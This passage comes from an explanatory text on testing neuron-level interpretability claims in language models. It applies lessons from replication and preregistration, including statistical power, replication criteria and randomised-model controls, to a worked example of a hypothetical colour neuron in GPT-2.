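Dropping failures after the run can make a false pass much more likely. Suppose the researcher writes 14 sentences, finds reasons to discard two in which the controls won, and requires 10 wins in the remaining 12. A neuron unaffected by colour would pass if it won any 10 of the original 14, which happens 9% of the time. With 12 fixed sentences, it would pass only 1.9% of the time.

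### Tests that are too hard

A critic can make a sound claim fail by using words in the wrong sense. If half the target words are like "orange" in "He peeled an orange", where it names a fruit, the neuron may correctly stay inactive on them. The critic can also miss the effect by reading the activation at a different token. The researcher's claim is about the last token of the colour word, so a low activation at "bucket" in "a purple bucket" doesn't contradict it. Even with a fixed rule for choosing the position, the token there can vary from prompt to prompt. Wilam left 19 of 188 Python constructs out of the main analysis because no single token filled the reading position in at least 80% of the prompts.

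The test can also include words the claim doesn't cover. The researcher's claim was about adjectives that give an object's colour, so it excludes "rainbow" and "striped". Lakens recommends that researchers state where they expect an effect to appear and where its absence would not count against their claim. Without such a statement, the researcher and the replicator can argue afterwards about what the claim covered.

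The best-known dispute over this kind of mismatch followed *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), in which 270 contributors replicated 100 published studies. The teams asked the original researchers for their materials and invited them to review each plan, but critics still found striking differences between replications and originals. Simonsohn (2016), in *Evaluating Replications*, repeats one of their examples, in which the original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Simonsohn takes no position on whether this changed the result. He objects that readers of the main article could not have known about it, and he asks replicators to report such differences where readers will see them.

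### Too few sentences

A short test also fails real effects. Suppose the colour neuron truly responds more strongly to colours than to controls in 80% of all suitable sentences. With 12 sentences and a pass mark of 10, its chance of passing is

66 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2² + 12 × 0.8¹¹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹² = 0.283 + 0.206 + 0.069 ≈ 0.56

The three terms are the chances of exactly 10, 11 and 12 wins. The neuron therefore fails 44% of such tests. Two teams that each wrote 12 sentences would reach opposite results about the same neuron 49% of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

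With 24 sentences, no pass mark gives exactly the same false-positive rate, so the table includes the nearest mark on each side. The table also shows a weaker neuron, which wins in 70% of sentences.

| Sentences | Wins needed | Indifferent neuron passes | 80% neuron fails | 70% neuron fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 44% | 75% |
| 24 | 18 | 1.1% | 19% | 61% |
| 24 | 17 | 3.2% | 9% | 44% |
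| 48 | 32 | 1.5% | 1% | 25% |

Doubling the number of sentences to 24 cuts the share of missed effects from 44% to 19%, even with a slightly stricter false-positive rate. These figures hold only if the sentences are independent, so the extra sentences need new words.

Choosing the number of sentences from the size of the original effect tends to give too few. Simonsohn (2013) explains why in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*. Journals mostly publish significant results, so published effects tend to be too large, as in the brain-imaging studies. If the original studies had a 50% chance of detecting their effects, replications designed to succeed 80% of the time would succeed only 51% of the time.

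The same mistake is easy to make with neurons. In the discovery set, the colour neuron's average activation was 1.9 on colours and 0.4 on controls, a gap of 1.5. Suppose the gap follows a bell curve across sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.52. If the true average gap were 1.5, activation would be higher on the colour than on the control in 99.8% of sentences, and 12 sentences would seem more than enough. But the researcher picked this neuron because its score was high. If the true average gap is 0.44, activation is higher on the colour in only 80% of sentences, and the test has the 44% failure rate above.

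### One result under four criteria

In the earlier worked example, the 12 held-out sentences gave an average gap of 0.75 (95% interval 0.42 to 1.08), and colours scored higher than controls in 10 of them. Suppose the researcher had decided in advance that a gap below 0.5 would be too small to matter, because 0.5 is the neuron's ordinary spread on everyday text. Whether she has replicated her finding depends on which criterion for replication she uses.

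| Criterion | Colour neuron | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as before | 0.75 is above zero | Pass |
| Statistically significant | 10 wins in 12, and the interval excludes zero | Pass |
| Original effect inside the new interval | 1.5 is above 1.08 | Fail |
| Large enough to matter | The interval includes values on both sides of 0.5 | Undecided |

The same thing happened in psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration repeated 97 studies that had reported positive results. Of these, 35 (36%) again gave a significant result in the same direction. If all the original effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have. The original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval in 47% of cases. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. When the project pooled the original and new data, 68% of the effects were significant.

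In the more recent *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 criteria they used, partly because not every criterion could be applied to every study. Pooling old and new data again gave the highest rate, but pooling is a poor choice for neurons because it mixes the inflated discovery score into the new estimate.

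Requiring only that the effect go in the same direction is too weak, because a neuron unrelated to the claimed feature would pass about half the time. Requiring statistical significance is better, but significance depends heavily on the amount of data. Lakens describes a study of whether hostile words make people judge others more harshly. The original effect was 3.01 standard deviations. A replication in many laboratories found 0.06, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.12. That is statistically significant, but detecting it reliably would take 4,362 people in each condition, and the replicators considered it too small to matter. Sentences are much easier to collect than human participants, and a researcher who runs 50,000 sentences through GPT-2 will find a significant gap for almost any neuron.

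The third criterion has the opposite fault, as Simonsohn points out. A big enough replication will exclude an inflated original figure even when the effect is real. This is almost certain to happen with a neuron that ranked first among 36,864. The criterion is also easier to pass when the replication is less precise. With only four sentences and the same average and spread, the colour neuron's interval would run from −0.08 to 1.58. The neuron would pass because the interval contains the original 1.5, even though the interval also contains zero.

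One could instead test whether the old and new effects differ, allowing for uncertainty in both. But the estimate from a small original study is so uncertain that almost no replication result will differ from it significantly. In an example from Lakens, the original study had 30 people in each group and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. A much larger replication found an effect of exactly zero, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

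A replication also has to test whether the effect is large enough to matter, which requires a minimum size. In *Small telescopes* (2015), Simonsohn proposes using the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication rules out effects of that size or larger, any real effect is too small for the original study to have detected reliably, and the replication has failed. Simonsohn calculates that when there is no effect, a replication needs 2.5 times the original sample to have an 80% chance of ruling them out. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, considers 80% too low for replications.

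Lakens objects that the 33% figure is arbitrary and that the method judges the smallest studies most harshly. A tiny study could detect only a large effect, so the replication has to rule out only a large effect. The method also suits a neuron search badly. With five colours and five controls, an ordinary test of one neuron has a 33% chance of detecting a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. But the researcher searched 36,864 neurons, and after correcting for that many candidates, a test based only on how the words rank can't establish a gap of any size with five words per list. It is simpler for her to choose the smallest gap she cares about and explain why. Lakens gives a precedent from another large replication, in which the original researchers said they would regard an effect of 50 milliseconds or less as negligible.

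### Four verdicts

A pass-or-fail test has to count uncertain results as either successes or failures. According to Simonsohn, the Open Science Collaboration treated them as failures by counting only significant results as successes, while its critics treated them as successes. He would describe the project's results as roughly 40 findings replicated, 30 not replicated and 30 inconclusive. The last two figures are approximate because the two statistical methods he compared gave clear failure rates of 25% and 37%.

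For the colour neuron, the researcher could choose among four verdicts by comparing the 95% interval for the average gap with her minimum of 0.5. The intervals in the table are invented.

| Verdict | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | The whole interval is above the minimum | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| Replicated in a narrower form | This is true for one part of the claim, separated in advance, but another part falls below the minimum | Common colours 0.9 to 1.3, rare colours −0.1 to 0.3 |
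| Not replicated | The whole interval is below the minimum | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes the minimum | 0.42 to 1.08 |

The result should count as replicated only if it also meets her earlier rule that at least 80% of the new colours exceed the activation threshold, because two colours with strong activations can raise the average enough to pass. If the average passes but fewer than 80% of the colours exceed the threshold, the claim about colour words in general has not replicated.

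In the example of a failure, the interval is entirely above zero, so the neuron does respond slightly more to colours, but by less than anyone said would matter. The inconclusive example is her actual result from 12 sentences. If 24 sentences had given the same average and the same variation between sentences, the interval would have been 0.53 to 0.97 and the verdict would have been "replicated". An inconclusive result is therefore a reason to write more sentences, but she should decide how many to add before running any of them. If she adds a few at a time and stops as soon as the interval is entirely above 0.5, she is more likely to get a "replicated" verdict by chance.

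A researcher can report that a claim replicated for some colours but not others only if she planned to separate them before running the test. If she planned separate analyses for common and rare colours, she tested a claim about each and can report that the one about common colours replicated. If she noticed only afterwards that "taupe" and "vermilion" had failed, the general claim has not replicated, and the claim about common colours is an idea for another test.

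### Why a revised claim needs new sentences

A neuron may respond only to "pink" and "purple", as neuron B does. If the researcher then revises her claim to "pinkish colours", the held-out sentences are still a valid test of the old claim, which failed, but they become a discovery set for the new one.

Revising the claim also makes a chance pass more likely, much as testing several neurons does, because she could have chosen warm colours, pale colours or colours of clothes instead. With ten such claims, each tested on its own 12 sentences, a neuron whose activity was unrelated to any of them would pass at least one test about 18% of the time. Most researchers would look at the readings and pick the claim that fitted rather than formally test all ten, but this has much the same effect.

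Publishing the readings also makes the set unfit for testing any claim that other people form after studying them. The researcher can write more sentences than she needs and set some aside without running them through the model. If the first batch makes her revise the claim, she can test the revision once on the sentences she set aside.

### Registering the test in advance

Preregistering a study means recording what you will do and what you expect to find before you start. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer note in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) that the practice is increasingly common in medicine and psychology, but that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) rarely discuss it. They also argue for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results.

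For the colour neuron, the plan would contain the decisions the researcher already makes before a test, together with the sentences or the procedure for producing them, the minimum gap and the rules for each verdict. A private plan would discipline the researcher just as well, but a public, dated copy also lets other people check that she kept to it. It makes missing results visible too, because a registered test with no report suggests an unpublished failure. The Open Science Collaboration registered its protocols publicly and reported every result, so its failures are part of the record.

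Registration gives weaker protection here than in psychology. An experiment with human participants takes weeks and leaves traces, but anyone can run 24 sentences through GPT-2 in seconds, see that the neuron passes and then register the test. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) lists the general problem of forming hypotheses after seeing the results among its objections to preregistration. The best protection is to register the test before the sentences exist. The researcher can register everything else, and then a colleague can write the sentences or a program can generate them from a random seed that someone else chooses after registration.

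Søgaard and colleagues present their discussion as a dialogue between the two sides. One worry is that registration may push the field towards confirming hypotheses and away from exploring, and another is that it may make researchers less willing to take risks. They also mention flag-planting, which means claiming an idea publicly before doing the work. These concerns are serious in a field where much of the progress has come from people looking around inside models. The team that found the " an" neuron in GPT-2 large couldn't have registered a search for it, since they didn't know what they would find.

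Researchers need to register only the final test, after most candidates have dropped out, and can describe the search before it as exploration. Lakens suggests waiting to replicate a finding until other people build on it, since nobody can predict which findings will become important and mistakes matter more once others build on them. A colour neuron that a safety monitor relies on therefore needs a registered test, but one that appears only in a blog post may never need one.

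Søgaard and colleagues also argue that preregistration must allow researchers to reclassify work as exploratory. This is reasonable if the plan turns out to be unworkable, for example because half the colours split into several tokens and the plan doesn't say which token to read. Reclassifying a test because the neuron failed it would defeat the purpose of preregistration. Researchers should report the registered result first, with its original verdict, and then any later analysis, labelled separately.

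### What a pass leaves open

A replication mainly shows that a result is reliable. The Open Science Collaboration points out that if a finding has another explanation, the same explanation may account for its replication. Even a registered test with 48 new sentences can therefore miss a confound, such as word length, that is present in both the original and the new sentences.

Even without a confound, a pass on colour sentences can't show that the neuron responds only to colours or that the model uses it. In Wilam's results during training, the readings became repeatable well before the neurons had most of their effect on the output. After the first 4.19 billion tokens, two separate draws of prompts already picked out largely the same neurons for each Python construct (84% overlap). But switching those neurons off at that point increased the prediction error by a median of only 0.06 nats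 more than switching off random ones, compared with 0.40 at the end of the main training.

Some of the apparent order inside a model is there without any training, so a neuron that responds to colours has not necessarily learned to do so. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version.

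They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples also activated it. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions largely overlapped. In a control version that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector at the input, scores fell almost to the level of guessing. The randomised models' scores therefore depended on consistent input. If "red" always enters as the same vector, even random weights turn it into a consistent pattern of activity, which an autoencoder can pick out and a language model can describe.

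Heap and colleagues allow that trained models may contain more than randomised ones. In small models, the randomised versions scored lower. Features from randomised models mostly responded to one token or a few, in both early and late layers, while those from the later layers of trained models depended less on particular tokens. A score for how well a description fits doesn't capture this difference.

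These features came from trained autoencoders, so the result doesn't transfer directly to neurons. Wilam tested neurons in an untrained copy of OpenCoder-1.5B. The top neurons from two draws of prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% expected by chance. A probe on the untrained model's neurons distinguished a Python construct from the same word in another role with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. Random weights were therefore enough to beat chance on both measures, though both figures were much higher after training.

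The colour researcher can check this by repeating her search and her test on a randomised copy of GPT-2 small. Heap and colleagues made two suitable kinds of copy. One randomises everything, including the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. In that copy, "red" and "purple" have nothing in common, so a neuron that fits the discovery colours should usually fail on new ones. The other keeps the trained embeddings. Colour words occur in similar text and probably have similar embeddings, so a neuron with random weights could respond to many of them, including some that she didn't use in her search. It could pass a fair test, and the claim that it responds to colour words would be true.
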